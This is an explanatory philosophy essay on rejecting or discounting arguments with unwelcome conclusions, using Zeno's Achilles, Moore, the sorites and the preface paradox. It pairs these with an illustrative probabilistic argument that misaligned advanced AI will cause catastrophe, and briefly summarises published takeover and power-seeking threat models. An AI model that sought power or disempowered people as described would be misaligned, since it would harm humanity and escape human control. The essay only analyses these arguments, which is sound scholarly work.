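# Rejecting deductive paradoxes and discounting probabilistic chains of argument

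## Two kinds of argument with an unwelcome conclusion

In philosophy, a paradox is an argument that starts from apparently reasonable assumptions and reaches an absurd conclusion. People usually respond by keeping their original belief and looking for the mistake. Arguments about the future can also reach conclusions that many people find hard to believe, such as the much-discussed recent argument that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. How far may a person set such an argument aside when she cannot say where it goes wrong? Two short arguments, one about a race and one about AI, show why this question has no single obvious answer. The probabilities in the right-hand column are invented for illustration.

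| | Achilles and the tortoise | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To catch the tortoise, Achilles must run to where it started, then to where it has crawled in the meantime, and so on through the whole series of runs. | People will build advanced AI (probability 0.8). |
| 2 | The series has no last run, because the tortoise crawls a little farther during each one. | If people build advanced AI, it will be misaligned (0.5). |
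| 3 | Nobody can finish a series of runs that has no last run. | If people build advanced AI and it is misaligned, it will cause a catastrophe (0.5). |
| Conclusion | Achilles never catches the tortoise. | Misaligned advanced AI will cause a catastrophe (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2). |

The Achilles argument comes from Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher born around 490 BC. He was defending his associate Parmenides' view that all change is an illusion. Zeno's book has not survived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes*, modern readers know his arguments through later writers such as Simplicius, who wrote about a thousand years after him. The conclusion that Achilles never catches the tortoise is plainly false. If he runs one metre a second, and the tortoise crawls at a tenth of that speed with a head start of 0.9 metres, he draws level after one second.

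The AI argument condenses several existing ones. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out and then criticises a three-step argument for existential risk ("x-risk"): superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed, the outcomes they pursue will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and a world with many such systems will very likely go badly. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) uses six premises.

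Three words in the table need definitions. "Advanced" means more capable than the most capable human, which is roughly what Grace means by "superhuman". "Catastrophe" has the definition that Cappelen and colleagues give for existential risk: human extinction, a drastic fall in the human population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. "Misaligned" is harder to define. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), finds that existing definitions share a common core of goals or behaviour that people did not intend or would not want. He points out that even a system that put slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would count as misaligned, though nobody expects it to cause a catastrophe. So anyone who assigns numbers to steps 2 and 3 has to use the same degree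 of misalignment for both.

### Valid and sound arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn, she does not own a Honda, therefore she owns a Saturn. We can tell that this argument is valid without knowing what she owns. A valid argument can also have false premises, as in "All toasters are golden; all golden things are time-travel devices; therefore all toasters are time-travel devices."

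A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true. The toaster argument is valid but unsound. Elizabeth's argument is sound if she owns one of the two makes and it is not the Honda. A valid argument cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so every sound argument has a true conclusion.

So a reader who knows that an argument's conclusion is false knows that the argument is unsound, which means that either a premise is false or the conclusion does not follow from the premises. If the premises are beyond doubt, the argument must be invalid. An open logic textbook from the CAUL OER Collective explains that true premises with a false conclusion are the only combination of truth and falsity that settles whether an argument is valid, because no valid argument can have it.

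A false conclusion shows that a deductive argument has a flaw, but the converse does not hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that finding a flaw in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false. For example, suppose someone argued during John Paul II's papacy that all popes live at the Vatican, that John Paul II lives at the Vatican, and that he is therefore a pope. The conclusion was true, but the argument is invalid because gardeners and guards can live there too.

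The Achilles argument is a deductive paradox, which is an argument that appears to be valid and to have true premises but a false conclusion. At least one of these appearances must be misleading, because a valid argument with true premises cannot have a false conclusion.

### Credence, odds and evidence

The steps of the AI argument are only probable, so we need different terms to describe it. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Her uncertainty is one minus her credence, or 0.2.

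Credences have to be consistent with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with a person whose credence is 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its denial. These add up to more than 1. If she bets according to her credences, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends $105 to get $100 back.

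A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses the example of American deaths in the year 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January died that year, so an American picked at random had about a 0.9% chance of dying. On the assumption that the person was 75 or older, the chance was 8.2%. This differs from the probability that someone who died was 75 or older, which was 57%.

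Steps 2 and 3 of the AI argument state conditional probabilities, which makes it a probabilistic chain, an argument in which each step is given a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps hold. A reader who doubts that anyone will ever build advanced AI can still have a firm opinion about step 2, because the probability in step 2 is conditional on someone having built it. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins in turn, stopping at the first head, which saves humanity. The chance of disaster is found by multiplying together each coin's probability of landing tails if it is tossed, which gives 6.25% for four fair coins.

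Three more terms describe how a credence changes. A prior is the credence a person has in a claim before she considers a given argument or piece of evidence, such as a doctor's credence that a patient has flu before the test result comes back. Odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial, so a horse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance of winning. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a flu test is positive for 90% of people with flu and 9% of people without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10.

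Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, connects the three:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The mortality figures illustrate the rule. If we don't know a random American's age, the odds that they died in 2000 are about 1 to 114. Suppose we then learn that the person was 75 or older. That was true of 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who lived, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. This raises the odds to about 1 to 11, or a probability of 8.2%, the same figure we got by counting directly. The person's age is strong evidence that they died, but they still very probably survived the year.

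### What an unwelcome conclusion shows

Everyone who has watched a faster runner overtake a slower one knows that the Achilles argument has a false conclusion, so the argument must contain a mistake, even if nobody can say what it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians had no fully worked-out theory of infinite sums until the nineteenth century, but the lack of one was never a reason to believe the conclusion.

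Someone can know that an argument contains a mistake without knowing what the mistake is. Diogenes the Cynic is said to have answered Zeno's arguments against motion by silently standing up and walking. This reply was inadequate, because Zeno had given reasons why motion is impossible and Diogenes did not show what was wrong with them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes* makes the same complaint about anyone who tries to refute the Achilles paradox by chasing a tortoise. Zeno would also have questioned the evidence, because a follower of Parmenides expects appearances to deceive. But for someone who trusts what she sees, the walk does show that Zeno's arguments contain a mistake.

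Nobody is in Diogenes' position with the AI argument, because its conclusion is a prediction that no one can demonstrate to be false. But many people have a strong sense that it is implausible. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into numbered premises, finds this view in the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He openly holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the study attributes to him the unstated premise that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary.

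The two arguments also differ in what would prove them faulty. One runner overtaking another is enough to prove the Achilles argument faulty. The AI argument ends in a probability of 0.2, so a safe and prosperous future would not prove it faulty, just as a dry day does not necessarily mean that a forecaster was wrong to give a 20% chance of rain.

Rewriting the AI argument as a deduction does not remove the difference, because it only moves the doubt from the strength of the steps to the truth of the premises. Deleting the numbers from the table is enough to produce a valid argument: if people will build advanced AI, if it will then be misaligned, and if it will then cause a catastrophe, a catastrophe is coming. The two-premise argument in *AI Survival Stories* already has this form. But a reader who was 50% confident in step 2 before the numbers were deleted is still 50% confident in it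 afterwards.

Suppose a reader finds 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 about right for the three steps but has a credence of 0.01 in the conclusion. Her four credences are inconsistent, like those of the person with the two betting tickets. The rules of probability require her to lower her credence in one or more of the steps, raise her credence in the conclusion, or do both, but they don't determine which. It is not obvious whether she should doubt the steps because the conclusion is implausible, or give the conclusion more credence because the steps are plausible.

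### Rejecting and discounting

A person who doesn't accept an argument may reject it, which means holding that it contains a mistake, or discount it, which means giving its conclusion less credence than the argument's stated probability. The size of the discount is the difference between the two numbers. For example, someone who reads the AI argument in the table, which has a stated probability of 0.2, and ends up with a credence of 0.05 has applied a discount of 0.15.

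Thorstad rejects a specific inference that many writers make. They observe that power would help agents with almost any goal, and predict from this that AI systems will seek power, even if that means permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. His objection does not include an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. He concludes that, at the least, the leading arguments fail to establish what they need to.

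Grace's list of objections is more tentative. She calls them gaps, and allows that any of them may be fillable, or already filled in writings she has not read. A reader who shares her doubts has grounds to discount the argument but not to call it mistaken. As *Why They Disagree* reconstructs his position, Andreessen mixes the two. He alleges a specific mistake, that the argument contradicts itself by assuming AI systems clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a literal-minded reading of a rule derails them. He also demands extraordinary proof, and that demand would apply even to an argument in which he could find nothing wrong.

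A person can reject an argument without discounting it at all. She may think that step 2 rests on a confusion and still put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 or higher, because she thinks it could happen some other way. As in the example of the pope at the Vatican, the argument is bad but its conclusion may be true. People can also discount an argument without rejecting it, as they do when they hear a clever case from a stranger, cannot fault it, and stay mostly unconvinced. Neither option is available with the Achilles argument. Zeno offers it as a proof, so anyone who is certain that Achilles catches the tortoise has to hold that it contains an error.

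Both sides of the debate about AI face arguments with unwelcome conclusions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out a reassuring argument in the same numbered style. The argument is that AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part, so people can limit the risk by limiting the relevant frailties. They have good reason to do that anyway, so there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as an AI takeover. A reader who finds that conclusion complacent but cannot immediately say which premise is wrong is in the same position as Andreessen. People who work on AI safety also face an unwelcome argument about their own work. *AI Safety* (2024) grants that AI threatens humanity but argues that, under certain assumptions, safety measures make the danger worse. The paper openly presents this as apparently sound reasoning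 to a highly implausible conclusion.

The case for expecting humanity to survive AI can also be a chain of probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways we might survive: AI research hits a scientific barrier, governments ban it, powerful systems turn out to have tolerable goals, or people manage to detect and disable the dangerous ones. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance of working if the ones before it fail will put the probability of destruction at one in ten thousand. Cappelen and colleagues think such optimism is unjustified and argue that each of the four faces serious difficulties. But a reader might doubt the one-in-ten-thousand figure before examining any of them, simply because it seems too low.

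## Rejecting a proof because its conclusion is false

One premise of the Achilles argument is that nobody can finish a series of runs that has no last run. The natural reason for believing it is that such a series would take for ever. Writing this reason out gives a version of the argument with three premises:

1. To catch the tortoise, Achilles must complete infinitely many runs, each ending where the tortoise was when that run began.
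2. Each run takes him some time, however little.
3. Infinitely many durations, each longer than zero, add up to an infinite duration.

If all three are true, Achilles needs an infinite time to catch the tortoise, which means that he never catches it.

Suppose that Achilles runs at 10 metres a second and the tortoise at 1 metre a second, and that the tortoise starts 100 metres ahead. Achilles covers the first 100 metres in 10 seconds, while the tortoise moves on by 10 metres. He covers those in 1 second, while it moves on by another metre, and that metre takes him 0.1 seconds. The total time after each run is 10 seconds, then 11, then 11.1, then 11.11. However many runs we include, the total never passes 100/9 seconds (11.111...), and each further run closes nine tenths of the gap between the total and that limit. So the infinite series adds up to 100/9 seconds. We get the same answer from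 the speeds alone, because Achilles gains 9 metres every second and has 100 metres to make up.

Premise 3 is therefore false. It looks true because it holds for many series. If every run took a second, infinitely many runs would take for ever. The total can be infinite even when the durations shrink. For example, one second plus half a second plus a third plus a quarter, and so on, eventually exceeds any length of time you choose. But when each duration is a fixed fraction of the one before, as in the race, the total is finite.

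It took people a very long time to work this out. Herman (2023), in *Emergence of Calculus*, credits the first known summation of a series to Archimedes, who lived some two hundred years after Zeno. Archimedes added a quantity to a quarter of itself, a sixteenth of itself and so on, and got four thirds of the quantity. But Greek mathematicians had no general notion of a limit, and Burn, writing on the history of the idea, describes how they used proofs by contradiction instead. According to Strick, in *Saint Vincent*, the Flemish Jesuit Gregory of Saint-Vincent was the first to solve the Achilles by recognising that the running times form a series whose limit is the moment of overtaking. His solution appeared in 1647.

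So for about 2,100 years people were right to reject Zeno's conclusion, even though they had no correct account of what was wrong with his argument. Some philosophers think the account is still incomplete. Thomas Kelly, in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*, the French translation of a 2005 paper, quotes David Armstrong's view that perhaps nobody has yet fully understood Zeno's arguments. But Armstrong was certain that they should not persuade anyone that things do not move.

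### Turning an argument on its head

People who reject the Achilles argument in this way are reasoning backwards, from the conclusion to the premises:

1. The argument is valid, so if its premises are all true, its conclusion is true.
2. Its conclusion is false.
3. Therefore its premises are not all true.

This is a Moorean reversal, named after the British philosopher G. E. Moore (1873–1958), who used it against colleagues who argued that time or the material world was unreal. In *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, William Lycan reconstructs Moore's reply to the claim about time. If time is unreal, nothing happens before anything else, so Moore did not have breakfast before lunch. But he did, so any valid argument that time is unreal has at least one false premise. Lycan points out that Moore can know this without knowing which premise is false, or even what the premises are.

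The reversal is itself a valid argument, but it proves its conclusion only if its first two lines are true. Someone who isn't sure the original argument is valid can draw only the weaker conclusion that the original argument is unsound. Someone who isn't sure the original conclusion is false needs a version of the reversal that works with probabilities.

### The premises cannot be more probable than the conclusion

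Call the conclusion of a valid argument C, and let A be the claim that all its premises are true. Because the argument is valid, A cannot be true unless C is true as well. C can also be true when A is not, since a bad argument may have a true conclusion. So the probability of C has two parts:

P(C) = P(A) + P(C is true and A is not)

The second part cannot be less than zero, and therefore:

P(A) ≤ P(C)

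The premises of a valid argument, taken together, cannot be more probable than its conclusion. If a person's credence that Achilles never catches the tortoise is 0.001, her credence that Zeno's three premises are all true can be at most 0.001, so she must be at least 99.9% confident that one or more of them is false. The limit is looser if she finds the conclusion merely unlikely.

The inequality limits her credence in the premises together and leaves open which of them she should drop. Here are four people who are all certain that Achilles catches the tortoise, with the credence each gives to the premises:

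| | Premise 1 (infinitely many runs) | Premise 2 (each takes some time) | Premise 3 (infinite total) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks that endless series can have finite totals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thinks that nobody can divide a distance for ever, so there are only finitely many runs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thinks that the shortest runs take no time at all | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is sure that exactly one premise is false, but has no idea which | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

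The first person is right, but she can't have learned it by watching the race, because all four saw the same race. The last person is in the position of Diogenes. She thinks each premise is more likely true than false, and she is also certain that they are not all true. There is nothing inconsistent in that, and in an argument with more premises her doubt about each one could be smaller still. (Strictly, probability theory gives a mathematical falsehood such as premise 3 a probability of 0 from the start, so the last three rows describe people who have not yet done the mathematics.)

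A fifth person, perhaps a loyal follower of Parmenides, could be sure of all three premises and satisfy the inequality by raising his credence in the conclusion to 1. He would then believe that Achilles never catches the tortoise, despite what the spectators think they saw. His credences are as consistent as the others', so the case against him has to rest on something besides the inequality.

### Moore's comparison of certainties

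Moore answered by asking which of the conflicting claims he was most certain of. Bertrand Russell had made an argument, resting on four assumptions, which implied that Moore did not know for certain that the thing in front of him was a pencil. Moore replied that he was more certain that he did know this than that any one of the four assumptions was true, "let alone all four". He agreed with Russell about three of them, but was less sure of each than he was about the pencil.

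Lycan turns this into a general view of proofs. A deductive proof, he writes, is only "an invitation to compare plausibility". The premises and the denial of the conclusion can't all be true, so we have to decide which is the least plausible. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart's argument against the reality of time assumes that pastness and futurity are "monadic" properties of events, meaning that an event has them by itself and not in relation to anything else. Moore's rival claim is that he had breakfast before lunch, as he always does and remembers doing today. Lycan thinks nobody could seriously be more confident of McTaggart's claim than of Moore's.

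The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Barry Stroud object that Moore begs the question by assuming what is in dispute. If a sceptic argues that nobody knows anything about the external world, it seems unhelpful to reply that you know you have hands. Lycan replies that Moore is comparing how credible two claims are, and that a sceptic can contest the comparison by showing that her premise is more credible. He complains that Stroud never tries to do this.

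But Stroud does offer an analogy. A duke has been murdered in a country house. The duke's secretary gives an apprentice detective a list of who was there. The apprentice eliminates every name except the butler's and announces that he knows the butler did it. His master points out that somebody missing from the list could have been in the house. The apprentice obviously can't reply that he knows the butler did it, so the master must be wrong. Stroud thinks Moore's reply to the sceptic is no better.

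Lycan answers that the apprentice made a mistake anyone can recognise, by trusting a list from a man who might himself be a suspect, and that Moore's belief in his hands involves no such mistake. This seems right about hands, but the analogy shows that the reversal has a condition. A person can't use her grounds for denying a conclusion against an argument that gives her good reason to distrust those grounds. The apprentice loses because his certainty depends on the list, and his master gives him good reason to distrust it. The master only raises a possibility, but it is a live one, because possible suspects do leave people off their lists. Zeno's argument gives the spectators no reason to distrust their eyes, because it contains nothing about eyesight. A follower of Parmenides who says that the eyes deceive us about motion needs a separate argument for that.

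Peter Unger accuses Moore of dogmatism, arguing that nobody has a right to hold a belief no matter what. According to Lycan, Moore never claimed that right. He accepted that science can overturn common sense, as it did when astronomers showed that the Earth moves and when physicists showed that a granite boulder is mostly empty space. But he denied that a philosophical principle alone can do the same.

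Kelly answers the charge of dogmatism differently. When we search an argument for a flaw and find none, either it has no flaw or it has one that we aren't clever or well informed enough to see. Kelly remarks that if keeping a belief because one favours the second explanation is dogmatism, it is an unusually modest kind, since it rests on doubt about one's own abilities. The sceptic, by contrast, has to trust the argument's appearance of flawlessness, although she refuses to trust appearances elsewhere. How well Kelly's defence works must depend on the argument. A hidden flaw is a good explanation when the argument is about infinity and nobody yet understands infinite sums, but a poor one when the argument is two short lines that many competent people have checked.

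Reversing the argument also doesn't show what went wrong. Michael Williams complains that Moore's reply to the sceptic is unilluminating for this reason, and Lycan partly agrees. Lycan likes Gilbert Harman's suggestion that philosophers collect sceptical arguments, reverse them all, and then develop a positive theory of knowledge by asking which premises to deny and why. With the Achilles paradox, rejecting the conclusion was enough to avoid a false belief about races, but people learned how to sum an infinite series only by looking for the faulty premise.

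### Particular judgements and general principles

Moore's comparison is only as reliable as our sense of which claims are more certain, and that sense can mislead us. Susanna Rinard's *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* gives an example that, like Zeno's, involves infinity. It seems obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than positive even numbers. It is much less obvious that two collections have the same size whenever we can pair off their members one to one. But we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on without leaving any number out, so the two claims conflict. Someone who kept the claim that seemed more certain at first would keep the wrong one.

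Rinard considers two ways of repairing Moore's rule. On the first, we should keep whatever seems most credible after careful reflection. But the sceptic still finds her own premises more credible after such reflection, so by this rule she should remain a sceptic. On the second, we should keep whatever really is most credible, which is true but just restates the question.

According to Rinard, Kelly agrees that an appeal to plausibility is not enough, and he offers another reason for siding with Moore. Philosophers regularly give up a general principle because of one convincing counterexample. Many gave up the view that knowledge is justified true belief after considering cases like that of a man who glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. His belief about the time is true, and he has a good reason for it, but he doesn't know what time it is. If one judgement about a particular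 case can be enough to reject a principle, it would be strange if a sceptic's principle about knowledge or evidence could be enough to reject thousands of such judgements, including that we know we have hands and that we know there is a table in front of us. Kelly concludes that the sceptic's argument succeeds only if we give almost no weight to judgements about cases, and then we could not accept a counterexample to any principle.

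Kelly's reasoning gives the right answer when applied to Zeno. Premise 3 is a general principle about durations, and it conflicts with every observation of a faster runner overtaking a slower one.

But it does not always give the right answer, as Rinard shows with two examples. In the first, a gambler thinks that tails becomes more likely whenever a fair coin has landed heads several times in a row. He then learns the principle that independent tosses of a fair coin are equally likely to come up heads. It conflicts with many of his particular judgements, and he should keep the principle and drop the judgements. In the second, a man who has never studied philosophy is certain that there is a book on the table, and thinks his certainty is justified. A philosopher describes a demon who tricks people into seeing books that are not there. The man realises that he can't rule this out, and that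 the same goes for nearly everything else he is certain of. Most philosophers would say that he too should accept a principle that conflicts with many of his judgements, and stop claiming justified certainty about any of these things, although he may still claim to know them. Rinard observes that the sceptic wants us to give up our claims to knowledge in the same way.

These examples refute any rule that settles the matter by counting judgements. In both, though, we can explain why so many judgements went wrong at once. The gambler misunderstands chance, and the man with the book had never thought of the demon. Anyone defending Zeno's conclusion would need a comparable explanation of why everybody seems to see runners overtake each other.

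Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He starts from David Lewis's term "Moorean fact", which means something we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. According to Pickavance, a person who treats a claim as a Moorean fact adopts a policy of judging every argument against it to be bad, and predicts that no argument will ever rationally undermine it. But a sceptic can adopt the same policy towards her own principle. Nor is it improper to keep a principle despite an apparent counterexample. For example, the sentence "This sentence is false" seems to be both true and false, yet very few philosophers respond by giving up the principle that nothing is both.

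Sometimes common sense supports every side of a conflict. Pickavance gives an example with three claims: I do not know that my lottery ticket will lose; I do know that I won't be able to afford a trip to France next summer; and I can extend my knowledge by competent deduction. If I know that I won't be able to afford the trip, I can deduce that my ticket will lose, and so come to know what I supposedly don't. Philosophers disagree about which claim to give up, and calling one of them common sense doesn't help, because they all are. Pickavance concludes that nothing is wrong with the sceptic's method. The sceptic almost never succeeds because her principles are less plausible than the claim that we know we have hands.

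### Can philosophy overturn common sense?

Lycan and Kelly allow science to correct common sense but deny that philosophy can. Rinard argues that this position is unstable, because scientific arguments against common sense depend on philosophical assumptions.

Rinard's main example is special relativity. We ordinarily think that if Joe's piano recital and Sarah's baseball game happened at the same time, that is simply a fact. According to special relativity, it is true only relative to a frame of reference, and no frame is more correct than any other. The rival neo-Lorentzian view makes the same predictions about every possible experiment but preserves the common-sense idea by holding that one frame is the correct one. Physicists prefer special relativity because it is simpler. So anyone who gives up the common-sense idea on their authority is relying, at least indirectly, on the principle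 that we should prefer simpler theories, and no experiment established that principle. If one philosophical principle can be more worthy of belief than a piece of common sense, she argues, then an argument made up entirely of such principles could overturn common sense without observation.

A defender of Moore might say that we trust the scientists' principle because science has a good record. Rinard answers that the very first scientist, with all the evidence for special relativity but no record of success behind her, could still reasonably prefer the simpler theory. A defender might also say that the simultaneity of two events was never as certain as the existence of one's hands. Rinard replies that evidence could count even against the belief that one has hands. Suppose you agree to donate your hands for a cancer drug, and the surgeons promise to replace them with perfect artificial ones.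 When you wake up, everything looks and feels the same. You should now believe that you have no hands, and that belief relies on judging that the operation explains your evidence better than a conspiracy of lying doctors would.

Rinard's argument succeeds against anyone who dismisses a philosophical argument merely because it is philosophical. It doesn't show that any actual argument for scepticism works, and she doesn't think any does. Elsewhere she has argued that it is irrational to accept scepticism about the external world, because those who accept it must then distrust the complex reasoning that led them to it.

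Her standard for a successful argument is also too lenient. She holds that an argument is "only as strong as its weakest premise", so that it can overturn a common-sense belief if each premise is more credible than the belief. But the conjunction of the premises must be more credible than the belief. Suppose someone who hasn't yet noticed any conflict is 85% confident that a conclusion is false and 90% confident of each of two premises, which they regard as independent. Each premise is more credible to them than the denial of the conclusion, so the argument passes her test. But their confidence that both premises are true is only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. When they discover that the premises entail the conclusion, they have slightly more reason to doubt the premises than to accept the conclusion, though with figures this close they should end up unsure.

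Moore did not need to worry about this, because a claim more certain than any one of four assumptions is also more certain than all four together. In closer cases, we have to compare the claim with the whole set. A person may reverse an argument when she has better grounds for denying its conclusion than for believing all its premises together. Anyone who has seen Achilles pass the tortoise has such grounds, even if each of Zeno's premises still looks true to her.

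## Small doubts that add up in a long proof

Someone who rejects the conclusion of the Achilles argument has only three premises to doubt, so she must seriously doubt at least one of them. In an argument with thousands of premises, her doubt about each one can be too small to notice. The classic example is the sorites paradox, whose name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), historians usually credit it to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. In the version below, we pile up 10,000 grains of wheat and take them away one at a time:

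- 10,000 grains make a heap.
- If 10,000 grains make a heap, then 9,999 grains do.
- If 9,999 grains make a heap, then 9,998 grains do.
- (and so on, one grain at a time)
- If 1 grain makes a heap, then 0 grains do.
- Therefore, 0 grains make a heap.

The first line is clearly true and the conclusion is clearly false. Between them are 10,000 step premises, and every step has the same form: "A", and "if A then B", therefore "B". This form of inference is among the least controversial.

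Each step also looks undeniable. To deny the step from 5,000 grains to 4,999, you would have to say that 5,000 grains make a heap and 4,999 do not. But nobody could tell the two piles apart by looking, and a single grain seems too little to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some Stoics worded the steps to make this clear, using "it is not the case that 5,000 grains make a heap and 4,999 do not" instead of "if 5,000 grains make a heap, then 4,999 do". This claim is very weak, but it is all the argument needs, so we will read the steps this way.

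### Adams's theorem

The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how uncertainty passes from the premises of a valid argument to its conclusion. His basic theorem, which he and Patrick Suppes both proved in the 1960s, sets a limit:

uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

The proof takes two steps. First, a valid argument's conclusion is at least as probable as its premises taken together, so the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. Second, the probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each one is false, because the sum includes every case in which a premise is false and counts cases with several false premises more than once.

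Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the second step with a matchbox of length 1. Two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, lie lengthwise in the box, and their lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises. The lengths add up to 1.7, so the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. The overlap stands for the probability that both premises are true. The premises have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2, so the uncertainty about the pair is at most their sum, 0.3.

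By the theorem, small doubts about the premises of a short valid argument leave room for only a small doubt about its conclusion. In Edgington's example, a student, John, reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. He then meets Bright, who says he isn't lecturing today, so John infers that Dullard is. If John is 99% confident of each premise, he should be at least 98% confident of his conclusion.

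But the theorem applies only when the conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose you think it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. Then you must think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. If the same figures describe who will beat whom at tennis, you can consistently assign any probability to Mary beating Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue.

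The guarantee shrinks as premises are added and eventually disappears. Suppose a lottery has ten tickets and exactly one winner. For each ticket, the claim that it will lose has a probability of 0.9. Together, the ten claims entail that every ticket will lose, which has a probability of 0. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets, each of the 10,000 premises has a probability of 0.9999, but the conclusion that follows from them still has a probability of 0.

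The sorites works like the larger lottery. Suppose someone is certain that 10,000 grains make a heap, that 0 grains do not, and that removing grains never turns a non-heap into a heap. Then exactly one of the 10,000 steps fails, just as exactly one ticket wins, so her doubts about the steps must add up to 1. If she spreads them evenly, she is 99.99% confident of each step and certain that they are not all true. She could also be certain of the steps between large piles and put all her doubt on those between small ones, since only the total is fixed.

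A lottery is the worst case, because no two of its premises can be false together. If the premises are independent, we multiply their probabilities, so ten premises at 0.9 each have about a 35% chance of all being true. If they are either all true or all false, the chance is 90%. The theorem gives an upper limit on the doubt that the premises pass on to the conclusion, and the actual amount may be much smaller.

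### Premises the argument can do without

Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, give a partial converse of the theorem that shows when the worst case is possible. If the premises are consistent with one another and each is essential, meaning that the argument would be invalid without it, then some consistent assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal the sum of the premises' uncertainties (or 1, if the sum is greater than 1). So no one can guarantee a smaller uncertainty from the form of such an argument alone.

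This limits the length of an argument whose premises are all essential. If each premise has an uncertainty of ε, the argument guarantees some confidence in its conclusion only if it has fewer than 1/ε premises. When ε is 0.1, nine premises guarantee a probability of at least 0.1, but with ten, the probability could be zero. Every step of the sorites is essential. If we leave out, say, the step from 5,000 grains to 4,999, we can accept all the others and still reject the conclusion by counting only piles of 5,000 grains or more as heaps.

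An argument can avoid the limit if its conclusion would still follow without some of its premises. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 say that they are Democrats. Taken together, the answers entail that exactly 629 are Democrats, but it would be rash to believe this, because a single wrong answer could make it false. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is much safer, because it would still be true if a few answers were wrong.

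They also work out a simpler case, in which all 1,000 people say that they are Democrats and each answer has an uncertainty of 0.02. The uncertainties add up to 20, so the answers don't guarantee any minimum probability that all 1,000 are Democrats. But the uncertainty that more than 900 are Democrats is at most 0.2. On average, no more than 20 answers are wrong, and the conclusion fails only if at least 100 are wrong. If the chance of 100 or more wrong answers were above one in five, the average would be above 20.

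If the errors are independent, the conclusion is safer still. If three premises each have a probability of 0.9, the uncertainty of the conclusion that at least two of them are true could be as high as 0.15, but it is only 0.028 if the premises are independent. Adams and Levine point out that independence is an empirical assumption, so some of our confidence in such conclusions doesn't come from logic.

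### Believing every sentence but not the book

In ordinary life, people hold beliefs with the same structure as the lottery paradox. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) describes a writer who believes every statement in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that the new one contains at least one. Makinson gives the real example of the mathematician R. L. Wilder, who thanked his colleagues in a 1952 preface and added that the errors "to be found herein" were not their fault.

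The statements in the book entail that everything in it is true. So the writer accepts every premise of a valid argument but rejects its conclusion, and he seems quite reasonable. Makinson tentatively answers that each of the writer's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He admits the unwelcome consequence that the writer must change his beliefs if he wants a rational set. The writer has good reasons for every statement in the book and for the preface, so it is hard to see which belief he should change.

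Degrees of belief remove the difficulty. Suppose that the book contains 5,000 statements and the writer's credence in each is 0.999. His doubts add up to 5, which is the number of mistakes he should expect. He can keep all these credences and still be nearly certain that the statements are not all true. He only has to give up the rule that if he believes two claims, he may also believe their conjunction, however many times he applies it. As Edgington notes, a single use of the rule is approximately right, but the uncertainty grows with each repetition.

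### Is vagueness a kind of uncertainty?

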